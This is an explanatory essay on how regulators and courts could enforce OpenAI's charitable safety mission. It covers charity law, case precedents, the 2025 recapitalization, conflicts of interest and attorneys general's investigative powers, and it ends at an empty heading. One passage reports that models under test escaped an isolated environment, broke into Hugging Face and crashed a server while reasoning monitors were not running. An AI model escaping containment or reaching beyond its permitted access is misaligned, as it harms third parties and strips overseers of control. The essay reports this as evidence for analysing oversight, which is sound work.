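# Enforcing the safety missions of AI labs: what regulators and courts can do

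## OpenAI's nonprofit structure and what other labs have promised

OpenAI is the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT. It is controlled by a charity, the OpenAI Foundation (the "Foundation", formerly OpenAI, Inc.), whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Other AI developers have also promised the public to be careful, in documents ranging from corporate charters to blog posts. Whether anyone can enforce such a promise depends on the kind of document it appears in and on who may go to court over it.

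On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the Foundation and the company beneath it, alleging that OpenAI had misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes claims under consumer-protection and public-nuisance law, but none under charity law, which had given Bonta's office its power over OpenAI in the previous two years.

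### Charities, attorneys general and courts

Legally, a charity is an organization that must use its property for a public purpose. It has no owners. It may earn money, pay salaries and own businesses, but nobody can take the surplus as profit. Its directors, the people who govern it, owe it fiduciary duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and decide with reasonable attention, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the organization and its purpose ahead of their own interests and anyone else's. Directors of an ordinary company owe the same two duties to the company and its stockholders, who have money at stake and can sue if they think the directors have breached those duties.

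A charity has no such stockholders, and the people it exists to help are often too many or too scattered to monitor it. In American states, the attorney general, who is the state's chief law officer, therefore supervises charities on the public's behalf. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity", as the Delaware Department of Justice noted in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

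Anyone else who wants to sue needs standing, the legal right to bring that particular claim. Courts generally look for a personal stake, such as an injury or a broken contract, and a share in something that should benefit all of humanity is not usually enough. A claimant who has standing can ask for money or for an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival, asked for an injunction to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. A federal judge refused in March 2025 but said she could bring forward a trial of his claims, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*.

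Most of the relevant law is state law, because in the United States the states create corporations and police charities. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law sets its directors' duties. It operates from California, where a statute gives the attorney general authority over out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets there. The California Attorney General's Office (2025) invoked that statute in its 27 October 2025 memorandum of understanding with OpenAI (the memorandum). Federal law affects the charity mainly through taxes. Section 501(c)(3) of the tax code exempts charities from income tax as long as they keep to charitable purposes and do not enrich insiders. Those conditions have little bearing on how to test or release an AI model.

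### From research charity to public benefit corporation

OpenAI's founders filed its certificate of incorporation on 8 December 2015, and a copy is attached to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) with which OpenAI registered as a charity in California. Under the certificate, OpenAI's purpose was to fund "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence", and the resulting technology was to benefit the public. The corporation was "not organized for the private gain of any person", and its property was irrevocably dedicated to these purposes. If OpenAI closed, whatever remained after its debts had to go to another tax-exempt nonprofit or to a government for a public purpose.

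The word "safe" does not appear in that purpose clause, although OpenAI told California on the registration form that it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology". OpenAI later amended the certificate, and by April 2025 the purpose was "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". *An Open Letter* (2025) quotes this wording from the certificate. The letter is from Not for Private Gain, a coalition of legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees that opposed the company's restructuring. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, takes the mission to include developing and distributing AGI safely. Her reading matters because a charity's directors answer for its purpose, and a purpose about sharing benefits would be hard to use against a reckless experiment.

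Donors gave the charity $130.5 million, far less than its leaders thought they needed for computing power and staff. In 2019 the leaders set up a for-profit arm that could take investors' money. OpenAI announced that the charity's board would control the arm and that its mission would come ahead of returns. The arm's operating agreement, a binding contract, put the mission above everything else, as Not for Private Gain pointed out in a later letter. Returns to investors and employees were capped, and any profit beyond the cap belonged to the charity. Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, put the cap at 100 times the capital invested, in a remark quoted in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in 2019.

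In November 2023 the charity's board used its control to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* recounts that a majority of the employees threatened to quit unless he came back, and within days he did. Jason Kwon, then chief strategy officer, reportedly told Helen Toner, one of the directors behind the dismissal, that her vote had violated her duties. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* counters that Toner sat on a charity's board and owed her duty to humanity, not to shareholders. The law therefore supported the directors, at least on the question of whom they served, but they still could not keep Altman out. The consumer group Public Citizen wrote to California's attorney general that the charity might now be under the effective control of its own subsidiary,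 and asked for an investigation.

By autumn 2024, the press was reporting that OpenAI planned to remove its business from the charity's control. Jennings opened a review on 9 October. On 6 December, Bonta's office wrote to ask how OpenAI planned to transfer assets that its charter dedicated to charity. On 27 December, OpenAI (2024) proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that its directors must balance against profit. The PBC would run the business, and the charity would receive shares in it and hire staff for work in health care, education and science but would no longer control it, as Fortune (2024) reported.

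OpenAI defended the change by arguing that a successful company would leave the charity better funded. According to Obsolete, it also told Bonta's office that many potential investors had stayed out of recent funding rounds because of the nonprofit governance. Zingales doubted this. He argued that a limit of 100 times one's money does not deter many investors, and that the real aim was to escape the charity's mandate. The coalition Not for Private Gain argued from the purpose clause that the mission concerns how AGI turns out for humanity, whoever builds it, and that no sum of money could advance that mission as much as control over one of the leading AI companies. This seems the stronger argument in charity law, where the test is the charity's purpose, not the size of its endowment. It is weaker as a prediction, because it assumes that the charity's board would use its control, and the board's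 one dramatic attempt to do so had failed.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) withdrew the plan to end nonprofit control, after talks with both attorneys general. The for-profit arm would still become a PBC, but under the charity's control and without the profit caps. Altman told employees that the caps had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but did not in "a world of many great AGI companies". The caps would have mattered only if OpenAI became extremely profitable, so removing them cost the charity nothing that year but could cost it a great deal later.

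### The structure since October 2025

OpenAI completed the change, known as the recapitalization, on 28 October 2025, after Bonta and Jennings each agreed not to oppose it in return for commitments on safety and governance. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC (OpenAI Group). At closing, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group's shares, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, which values the whole company at around $500 billion. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The warrant partly replaces the profits the Foundation would have collected above the old caps.

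The Foundation's 26% stake would not normally be enough to control OpenAI Group, but the Foundation also holds all of the Class N stock, a separate class of shares. These shares carry the right to appoint every director of OpenAI Group, and the Foundation can replace those directors at any time. OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to rewrite its mission or to create other shares that vote on directors. The arrangement lasts as long as the Foundation keeps the stock, and under the memorandum, the Foundation's board decides when, "if ever", to give it up.

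The Foundation's board has nearly the same members as the board it supervises. At the recapitalization, every Foundation director also sat on OpenAI Group's board except Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can require safety measures or halt a release. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the Foundation's control "illusory" at the time, arguing that the nonprofit had never visibly imposed its values on the business. Some evidence against his view has since emerged. Kolter testified in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed. Not for Private Gain's *Update* (2026) counts this in OpenAI's favour but notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows when or why the committee did so. It also found no public sign that the Foundation had any staff for overseeing the company.

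The Foundation's shares and share rights were worth about $167 billion on paper at the end of 2025, and it made about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) reported that OpenAI filed for a stock market listing in June 2026. A listing would bring in many more stockholders with an interest in profit, which would make the Class N stock more important.

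### Five kinds of commitment, by legal force

A charitable purpose written into a charter, like the one in the Foundation's certificate, is the most binding kind of commitment. The directors may not use the Foundation's property for other purposes, and an attorney general can take them to court if they try. Closing the organization would not free them from this duty, because the assets would have to stay in charitable or public hands. The drawback is that the purpose is vague. A judge can tell that spending the Foundation's money on a director's personal luxuries does not benefit all of humanity, but would have much more trouble deciding whether releasing a particular model does.

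An agreement with a state is narrower and more exact than a charitable purpose. In the memorandum, OpenAI accepted specific terms, agreed that the Superior Court in San Francisco would settle disputes, and gave up any right to end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent. Those terms, such as who chairs a committee, should be easier to enforce than the mission itself. The agreement still ranks below the charitable purpose because it has only two parties and covers only what they wrote into it, while the charitable purpose covers everything the Foundation does.

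A PBC's public purpose has a quite different legal effect from a charity's, even when the wording is similar. In OpenAI's case the wording is the same, because OpenAI Group's certificate adopts the Foundation's mission. Directors of a PBC ordinarily weigh the purpose against stockholders' returns, and only stockholders can sue them for weighing it badly, so most of the people who can sue want higher returns. OpenAI Group's certificate is stricter on safety and security issues, allowing directors to consider only the mission. It includes this rule because two attorneys general insisted on it, and other PBCs don't have to have one.

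A published safety framework describes how a developer will test its models and what it will do about dangerous ones. These frameworks began as voluntary policies, but California's SB 53, a 2025 law, now requires large developers to publish one. OpenAI issued its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply, and faces penalties for breaking it. Such a framework may be more useful to outsiders than a PBC's purpose because the state can enforce it. But developers write their own frameworks, and Not for Private Gain describes the Frontier Governance Framework as a "watered-down version" of OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework that lacks, for instance, the commitment to stop developing a model further once it reaches certain critical capabilities.

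Public statements are the weakest commitments. In its Charter, a statement of principles on its website, OpenAI promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before it does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. The memorandum obliges OpenAI Group to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles by which the company will pursue its mission, but contains no separate duty to stop and assist. OpenAI has said little publicly about how it regards the promise today. A state can still sue over public statements that mislead people, and Bonta's complaint alleges, among other things, that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices.

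Most of OpenAI's competitors start further down this scale. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a PBC with no charity above it, and relies instead on a trust that can elect directors. Musk's xAI, which develops Grok, was also a PBC, but it dropped that status and is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX.

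## When a charity's mission binds its directors

The purpose clause in a charity's founding document binds its directors in two ways, even though it is only a sentence or two long and doesn't tell them how to make any particular decision. First, a corporation has only the powers that its certificate of incorporation gives it. If directors use its money or its votes for something outside the stated purpose, the act is *ultra vires*, or beyond the corporation's powers, and a court can stop it. Second, directors personally owe loyalty to the purpose and must answer in court if they betray it. Courts in California and Delaware agree on both points but view a charity's property differently, and OpenAI has ties to both states.

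### Charitable trusts and nonprofit corporations

A founder sets up a charitable trust by giving property to trustees with instructions to use it for a public purpose. The trustees must follow the instructions, and trust law forbids them from doing almost any business with the trust themselves. The Foundation is a nonprofit corporation, so it owns its property outright, as any company does, and its directors have more freedom than trustees to buy, sell and change plans.

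California courts apply part of trust law to charitable corporations as well. They treat everything such a corporation owns as if it were in trust for the purposes in its articles of incorporation (called a certificate in Delaware), even if the donors never specified what their gifts were for.

The California Court of Appeal applied the rule strictly in *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977). An order of Franciscan sisters had run a Los Angeles hospital through a nonprofit corporation since 1927. In 1971 the corporation leased the hospital to a private operator for 25 years, for at least $800,000 a year at first and $1 million later. It planned to spend much of the rent on free clinics for poor patients. The attorney general objected, and the court agreed with him. The corporation's articles listed several purposes, including "acts of Christian charity", but the judges thought that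 all of them depended on running a hospital. They also considered what the corporation had done for 44 years and how it had described itself to donors and tax authorities. They were willing to assume that the clinics were a desirable use of the money, but held that the corporation could not "cease to perform the primary purpose for which it was organized". If it stopped running the hospital, it would have to give up its assets.

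The judges relied on *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, a 1964 case in which three trustees of an osteopathic college sued the other 23 for turning it into a conventional medical school. The Supreme Court of California let the suit go ahead, although nobody argued that conventional medicine was worse to teach.

In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Supreme Court of Delaware declined to hold a charitable corporation's directors to the stricter rules for trustees. F.M. Kirby had set up the corporation, a family foundation, in 1931. His grandson Fred, who ran it, secretly made his own wife and children members, which gave them votes in choosing the directors. He and they later removed his three siblings from the board. The siblings sued, and the attorney general joined them and asked the court to apply the trustee rules to Fred. The court reasoned that a founder who chooses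 a corporation also chooses "the far more flexible and adaptable principles of corporate law". Fred had treated his siblings badly, but he owed his duties to the foundation, whose assets had grown from $15 million to $195 million under him.

The Delaware court did set a limit. An ordinary company can pursue almost any lawful business, but a charity's directors have a "special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". They exceed the corporation's powers if they do something that poses "a palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals. Directors can make many bad decisions without failing this test or the one the California judges used, which was whether the charity was still doing its main job.

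### The argument for enforcing OpenAI's mission

To persuade a court that OpenAI's directors had violated their duties by neglecting safety, an attorney general would have to establish four premises:

1. The Foundation holds its assets for the mission.
2. The mission includes safety.
3. OpenAI's conduct departs from the mission.
4. The departure lies outside the directors' discretion.

OpenAI can hardly deny that the Foundation's assets must be used for its mission. OpenAI's founders irrevocably dedicated the property to that mission in 2015, and in the memorandum OpenAI agreed that the Foundation holds charitable assets in California and must carry out the purpose in its certificate. But OpenAI can dispute which assets are charitable. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to Bonta's office, OpenAI's lawyers argued that the charitable assets were mainly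 the nonprofit's shares in the for-profit arm. They wrote that the nonprofit had transferred other assets to that arm in 2019 in return for a stake that matched an independent valuation. If they are right, the models and computers belong to the business, and the charity's purpose does not apply to them directly.

This objection narrows the claim but doesn't defeat it, because the shares carry votes. The nonprofit law scholars Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024) described OpenAI's corporate structure as a means of protecting its charitable purposes. In *Oberly*, the attorney general complained that Fred Kirby had voted the foundation's shares to put himself on company boards. The Supreme Court of Delaware allowed this "in the absence of some threat or harm" to the foundation's interests, which implies it might not allow a harmful vote. The Foundation's Class N stock lets it appoint and remove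 OpenAI Group's directors, so leaving reckless directors in place could be a misuse of a charitable asset. Not for Private Gain takes this view in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), and adds that the attorneys general could also act if, for commercial reasons, the Safety and Security Committee failed to halt a dangerous release.

Whether the mission includes safety depends first on OpenAI's certificate. By February 2025 it gave the purpose as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, "including by conducting and/or funding artificial intelligence research". The nonprofit-law scholars Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz quoted this version in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025). Another sentence, reproduced in ProMarket, says the corporation "may also" support "efforts to safely develop and distribute such technology". This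 is only a permission, so a director who did nothing about safety would not violate it. A duty of safety has to come from the main statement of purpose, because AGI that causes a catastrophe does not benefit all of humanity. OpenAI has made this fairly easy to argue by describing its mission, in its letter to Bonta, as "developing safe AGI for the benefit of humanity".

It is harder to determine how much safety the mission requires. "Benefits all of humanity" also covers free access to ChatGPT, medical research and scientific discovery, which can conflict with caution. In the letter, OpenAI counted free access as part of its mission and warned that if it could not compete, AGI might end up with a few companies that have no charitable mission. A director could therefore argue in good faith that a quick release benefits humanity more than a slow one. OpenAI's purpose has no test as clear as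 whether a hospital has closed. In this respect it is closer to the Kirby foundation's purposes, which were "religious, charitable, scientific, literary and educational" and so excluded very little.

A court could use other documents to make the clause more definite. Long-term safety is one of the principles in OpenAI's Charter, and Not for Private Gain argues that the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project shows the mission is more than building AGI. California judges would probably consider this material, as they did the hospital's statements about itself. Delaware judges are more reluctant. In *Oberly*, the siblings relied on a letter in which their father hoped later generations of the family would help manage the foundation. The court gave the letter no legal weight because the certificate was clear, but said such a letter might help resolve an ambiguity. OpenAI's clause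 is surely ambiguous enough for a Delaware court to consider the Charter.

OpenAI could also deny that it had departed from the mission, because an organization can pursue a purpose badly without abandoning it. The *Queen of Angels* judges had to decide whether the corporation would stop running a hospital, not how well it ran one. OpenAI still tests its models and sometimes delays them, so it could describe almost any lapse as a mistake made while pursuing the mission. The people who make such mistakes usually work for OpenAI Group, while the charitable duty falls on the Foundation's directors. An attorney general would have to connect the mistakes to those directors, for instance by showing that they knew of a danger and used none of their powers to reduce it.

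Even a proven departure from the mission might be within the directors' discretion. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors who informed themselves and had no personal stake acted properly, and do not ask whether their decision was wise. The Delaware Supreme Court extended this protection to charities, except where directors pose a "palpable and identifiable threat" to the charity's purpose. The open letter Not for Private Gain applied that phrase to OpenAI's first restructuring plan. The phrase fits that plan well, since giving up control of the business was a single, identifiable act that would have taken away the charity's main influence over AGI. It fits everyday safety decisions less well, because experts often disagree about how dangerous a model is, and a court might not call a threat palpable if serious experts doubted that it existed.

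Judges defer to directors who made an informed decision, which is probably the weakest point in the argument that a charity's mission binds its directors. An attorney general could get around this by challenging how the directors decided instead of what they decided. Directors who ignored a known danger, or never arranged to hear about dangers, have a weaker claim to deference, and directors with money at stake have almost none.

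### A release, a safety team and a missing word

Suppose OpenAI Group's testers find that a new model can help people build biological weapons, and the company releases it anyway to get ahead of a competitor. If the Safety and Security Committee read the warning, took advice and judged the safeguards adequate, a court would probably not interfere, even if the committee was wrong. If the committee allowed the release to protect revenue, the attorney general would have a strong case, because revenue is not the charity's purpose and OpenAI Group's charter excludes revenue from safety decisions. If nobody warned the committee, the attorney general could claim that the directors had failed to keep themselves informed. That claim would also be hard to win, but the judge would not have to decide what benefits humanity.

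An incident in the summer of 2026, which involved tests rather than a release, raised the question of what the committee knew. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Not for Private Gain (2026), which compiled its account from OpenAI's disclosures, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that the tests did not need to stop. On 4 July the AI agents crashed an internal server, and on 7 July OpenAI resumed its tests of hacking ability. The monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the tests involved. This is good evidence that staff underestimated a serious risk, but it is not yet evidence against the directors, because the public does not know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. OpenAI could also cite the two delays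 that the committee requested, which Kolter said met no pushback.

Closing a safety team would be weaker grounds for a case. The *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy website critical of the company, counts four teams that OpenAI dissolved over roughly two years: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. It dates the end of Preparedness to just before the Hugging Face attack. But no clause in the certificate or the memorandum requires OpenAI to keep a particular team, and courts usually let management decide how to organize staff. The sisters' corporation could presumably have closed a ward, as long as it kept the hospital. An attorney general would have to show that OpenAI had stopped doing the work, or that the committee no longer had anyone to warn it about dangerous models. If the team would have checked a model that was released later, its closure might be more useful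 as evidence in a case about that release.

OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission description in a tax return, which is less direct evidence that it changed its purpose than it may first appear. Charities describe their mission every year to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. The IRS can use these descriptions to decide whether a charity still deserves its tax exemption, according to Simon Willison (2026), who collected OpenAI's descriptions for 2016 to 2024. The 2020 description, reproduced by Fortune (2026), said that OpenAI wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology". A later version described AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed that "safely" was missing from the filing for 2024, which became public in November 2025.

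The certificate changed in the opposite direction from the tax return. Its 2015 purpose clause did not mention safety, but the version scholars were quoting in 2025 did. In the memorandum, OpenAI agreed to keep the mission as the certificate then stated it. Jennings's reading of the mission, published a day later in Delaware News (2025), suggests the sentence about safety was still there. OpenAI also says the nonprofit remains dedicated to the same mission. The edit to the tax return therefore did not release the directors from any obligation.

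Changing the purpose would be much harder. As Chan Loui and Horwitz explain in Bloomberg Law, the attorney general takes part and a court typically has to approve the change. The court first decides whether the old purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. If it has, the new purpose must be as close as possible to the old one. Chan Loui and Horwitz doubted that OpenAI could meet this test in 2025, because investors' dislike of nonprofit control does not make a purpose impracticable.

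OpenAI's old tax returns could help an attorney general. In *Queen of Angels*, the California Court of Appeal treated the corporation's statements to tax authorities as evidence of its main purpose, and a judge could use OpenAI's references to safe AI in the same way. Like OpenAI, the trustees in *Holt* had decided to delete a word, "osteopathic". The plaintiffs had a case because the college was going to teach a different kind of medicine, and an attorney general would similarly need to show that OpenAI's work had changed along with its wording.

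### Why courts enforce loyalty more readily

Courts can judge self-dealing more easily than a failure to pursue a mission, because they can trace where money went without knowing anything about AI. The clearest cases are outright gifts to insiders. In *Lynch v. Spilman* (1967), a Supreme Court of California case, the attorney general sued over land that a nonprofit had distributed to its own members when it dissolved.

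In *Queen of Angels*, a less obvious example, the religious order behind the hospital claimed $16 million for the sisters' past work. The hospital's board settled by promising $200 a month for every sister over 70. At the time 129 sisters qualified, some of whom may never have worked at the hospital. The court struck down the agreement because the sisters had donated their work and the hospital owed them nothing. It did not have to evaluate medical policy to decide this.

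Delaware also makes directors prove that a deal was fair if they have a personal interest in it and no independent directors have approved it. The Kirby foundation held 15% of Alleghany, a company that Fred Kirby chaired, and tax law required it to sell most of the stake. All four of the foundation's directors owned Alleghany stock. They swapped the foundation's shares for American Express shares that Alleghany owned, and the attorney general sued. The Supreme Court of Delaware required the directors to prove that both the negotiations and the price were fair. They won because the foundation's lawyer had bargained for weeks with Alleghany's investment bank and any other buyer would probably have paid less. A court reviewing the release of an AI model has no market price to consult. The judges also noted that a director can be disloyal by profiting from confidential information even if the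 charity loses nothing.

These rules matter for OpenAI because its leaders hold stakes in companies that do business with it. The *OpenAI Report Card* alleges a pattern of self-dealing, based on documents from Musk's lawsuit and on press reports. It lists a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. OpenAI signed the contract about two months after the memorandum. Altman also has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion company that has been negotiating to sell electricity to OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. The website cites a May 2026 U.S. News report on a court filing for the figure that Altman's stakes in roughly nine such companies total more than $2 billion. It also says that the House Oversight Committee has opened an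 investigation, and that ten state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI lists its shares.

A stake in a supplier does not prove disloyalty, even if the sums are large. OpenAI might have needed the chips and paid a fair price, and directors without shares in Cerebras might have approved the contract. The judges in *Queen of Angels* considered a similar arrangement, in which one of the hospital's directors was also its lawyer and was due to share a fee for arranging the lease. They called his mixture of roles "legal and professional dynamite" but allowed the fee because he appeared to have disclosed his interests and stepped aside where necessary.

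OpenAI defended itself in general terms against claims of private gain in its May 2025 letter, before it signed the Cerebras contract. Its lawyers wrote that it had adopted a stronger conflict-of-interest policy after the events of November 2023 and had negotiated its arrangements with Microsoft at arm's length. They added that a charity may work through a for-profit business that also makes money for employees and investors, as the Mozilla Foundation does with the company behind the Firefox browser. These points answer the charge that any private profit is improper, but they do not show that a particular contract with a director's company was fair. Showing that would require the price, the alternatives and the minutes of the board's vote.

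An attorney general would face a further difficulty because the business signs these contracts, whereas *Oberly* concerned a charity's own transaction. A bad contract would hurt OpenAI Group first and the Foundation only as a stockholder, so the attorney general would probably have to argue that the Foundation's directors had failed to protect the value of its shares. Winning would also do little directly for safety, because a court that found a chip price unfair could order repayment but would have no reason to examine how OpenAI tests its models. Still, the case might reveal which directors put their own interests first, and that could weaken their claim to deference in a dispute about safety.

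### Delaware law or California law

Courts normally apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes about directors' duties, under the internal affairs doctrine. Delaware law would therefore govern the duties of the Foundation's directors, although its headquarters and much of its property are in California. The nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations that petitioned Bonta in April 2025 argued that the doctrine did not apply to OpenAI. In OpenAI's reply the following month, its lawyers declined to address the question, writing that choice of law was "not profitably addressed" while the company was cooperating with both attorneys general.

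The parties settled part of the question five months later. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's directors owe duties of loyalty and care as Delaware law defines them, and disputes about the memorandum go to a court in San Francisco. A Californian judge may therefore have to apply *Oberly*. But OpenAI also agreed that the Foundation holds charitable assets in California "which benefit the People of California", and each side reserved its rights in other litigation. Bonta can therefore still argue that the Foundation's Californian assets are held in trust for its purpose, as the hospital's were.

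The choice between Delaware and California law would probably make little difference in a case about a rushed release, because judges in either state would hesitate to overrule an informed board on a technical question. It could matter more if OpenAI kept the Foundation's name and money but gradually replaced its work on AGI with ordinary philanthropy. Delaware judges would look for a clear threat to the Foundation's purpose, and the directors could argue that curing diseases benefits humanity too. Under *Queen of Angels*, a California case, that argument would fail if the court found that overseeing AGI was the Foundation's primary purpose, since a charity may not give up its main work for other work that is equally good.

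## How attorneys general supervise a charity

An attorney general who suspects that a charity's directors have neglected its mission needs evidence before suing them, and most of that evidence is in the charity's own files. California makes charities report to the state regularly and lets its attorney general demand documents and sworn testimony without filing a lawsuit. Delaware requires much less from charities, and its attorney general relies on broader and older powers.

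### Registration and reports in California

California's rules are in the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act (the Supervision Act), which begins at section 12580 of the state's Government Code. *Government Code section 12581* applies the Act to charitable corporations, trustees and others who hold property for charitable purposes. An earlier edition of the statute, the California Government Code's *Uniform Supervision Of Trustees For Charitable Purposes Act* (2009), defines charitable corporations to include those from other states that do business or hold property in California for charitable purposes. That definition brings the Foundation, a Delaware corporation, under Bonta's supervision. A charity cannot avoid the Act by writing different rules into its documents. The Act exempts religious organizations, schools and hospitals from registering and reporting,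 but not research laboratories.

California's *Government Code section 12585* requires a charity to register under oath within 30 days of first receiving property. The attorney general's rules in the *California Code of Regulations* also require it to file its articles of incorporation and bylaws. The attorney general keeps these papers in a public register, so anyone can compare a charity's activities with the purpose its founders wrote down.

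Registered charities then send in periodic sworn reports on what they own and how they manage it. The 2009 edition adds stricter rules for charities with yearly revenue of $2 million or more. They must have independent accountants audit their financial statements and make the results public within nine months of the end of the year. They also need an audit committee that excludes staff, the chief executive and anyone with a material financial interest in a company that does business with the charity. The board of every charity, whatever its size, must check that the pay of its chief executive and finance chief is "just and reasonable".

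Large transactions require a separate notice. One statute, reproduced in the Urban Institute's *State of the Nonprofit Regulatory Environment in California*, requires a nonprofit to notify the attorney general in writing 20 days before it disposes of assets that it holds in charitable trust. The report lists a parallel section for "public benefit corporations", which in California's nonprofit law means charities, not companies like OpenAI Group. Twenty days would be very little time to examine a transaction as complicated as OpenAI's recapitalization, which Bonta and Jennings reviewed for more than a year. OpenAI might also argue that rules for California's own nonprofits do not cover a Delaware corporation, although it accepted separate notice duties in its 2025 agreements with the two states.

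The penalties for breaking the Supervision Act are small for an organization of OpenAI's size. *California § 12591.1* sets a maximum of $10,000 for a violation meant to deceive or defraud, and also provides for cease-and-desist orders. *Section 12598* (2024) of the California Government Code also lets the attorney general refuse, suspend or revoke a charity's registration. That would probably worry the Foundation less than a charity that depends on donations, because the Foundation's wealth is almost entirely in OpenAI Group's shares.

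### Financial reports and AI safety

California designed these reports to show whether people are stealing or wasting charitable money, but they can also help an outsider judge whether the Foundation is equipped to oversee OpenAI Group. Not for Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had any staff for that work, and an outsider could check the Foundation's accounts for salaries for such staff. Tax returns can also help, since Ebrahim noticed in one that the word "safely" was missing.

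The reports reveal little about whether OpenAI tests its models carefully. The Supervision Act does not require them to include test results, security breaches or a committee's attempts to delay a release. The Foundation files the reports, but the people who build and test the models mostly work for OpenAI Group. Even some of the Act's financial rules would not cover OpenAI's most contentious conflicts of interest. Reviewing Altman's salary, for example, will not tell a board much about his stakes in OpenAI's suppliers. The audit committee rules strictly limit who may check the accounts, but the Act has no equivalent rules for the people who decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

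Annual reports are also slow. The 2009 edition makes them due four months and 15 days after the accounting year ends. If the Foundation's year ends in December, a report covering the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would not be due until mid-May 2027, and the audited statements could be filed as late as the end of September. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July 2026. AI safety statutes such as SB 53 require developers to report serious incidents much sooner.

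### Demanding documents and testimony

An attorney general who wants to know about safety therefore has to ask. Government Code section 12588 lets California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigate whether a charity is carrying out its purposes as its articles of incorporation require. In OpenAI's case, that covers the mission as well as the finances. Bonta does not have to show wrongdoing by the directors before asking whether OpenAI is pursuing its mission safely.

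The attorney general can summon the charity's directors, or any other person or company, to testify under oath and produce documents. Under the 2009 edition of the Act, he sends an order at least 14 days before the witness must appear. The order has the same force as a subpoena, so a court can enforce it if the witness refuses. A witness who thinks the order is excessive can ask the court to narrow, postpone or suspend it.

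After the Hugging Face attack, Bonta could have used this power to order the Foundation to hand over the Safety and Security Committee's minutes for June and July 2026. He could also have asked employees of OpenAI Group whom they told about the suspicious activity that staff noticed on 27 June. Their answers would help establish whether the directors knew that models had already escaped from their test environment, and a claim against the directors would depend heavily on that.

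The power has some limits. Much of the statute's list of documents concerns finance, such as evidence of "assets, liabilities, receipts, or disbursements", but it also mentions memoranda and papers, which should cover minutes and internal messages. Witnesses only have to appear in the county where they live or where the attorney general finds them. Kolter, who chairs the committee, teaches in Pittsburgh, so Bonta might need a Pennsylvania court's help to question him.

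A letter is a gentler way to ask for information. On 6 December 2024, Christopher Lamerdin, a deputy attorney general in Bonta's office, wrote to OpenAI, which the office was already investigating. He asked about the restructuring plan and the value and transfer of OpenAI's charitable assets, and gave the company until 8 January to answer. The office later declined to tell The Markup whether OpenAI had replied, saying it could not comment on an ongoing investigation. Such secrecy can protect witnesses and evidence, but it also prevents the public from judging how hard the office is pressing the company.

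The following September, Bonta and Jennings raised safety more directly in a letter to OpenAI about their "serious concerns" over ChatGPT and its effects on children and teenagers. They had met the company's lawyers earlier that week, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. The letter did not order OpenAI to do anything, but the company needed both officials not to oppose its recapitalization, so it had a strong reason to take their concerns seriously. The officials lost most of that leverage when the deal closed in October.

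Investigations can also end in a settlement. Under the 2009 edition of the Act, a charity that the attorney general accuses of a violation can sign an assurance of voluntary compliance, in which it promises to stop the alleged conduct but does not admit wrongdoing. A court must approve the assurance. If the charity breaks its promise, the attorney general can ask the court to hold it in contempt, which is usually quicker than proving the original violation. The court may also reopen the matter if the public interest requires it.

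### Delaware's powers and its 2026 investigation

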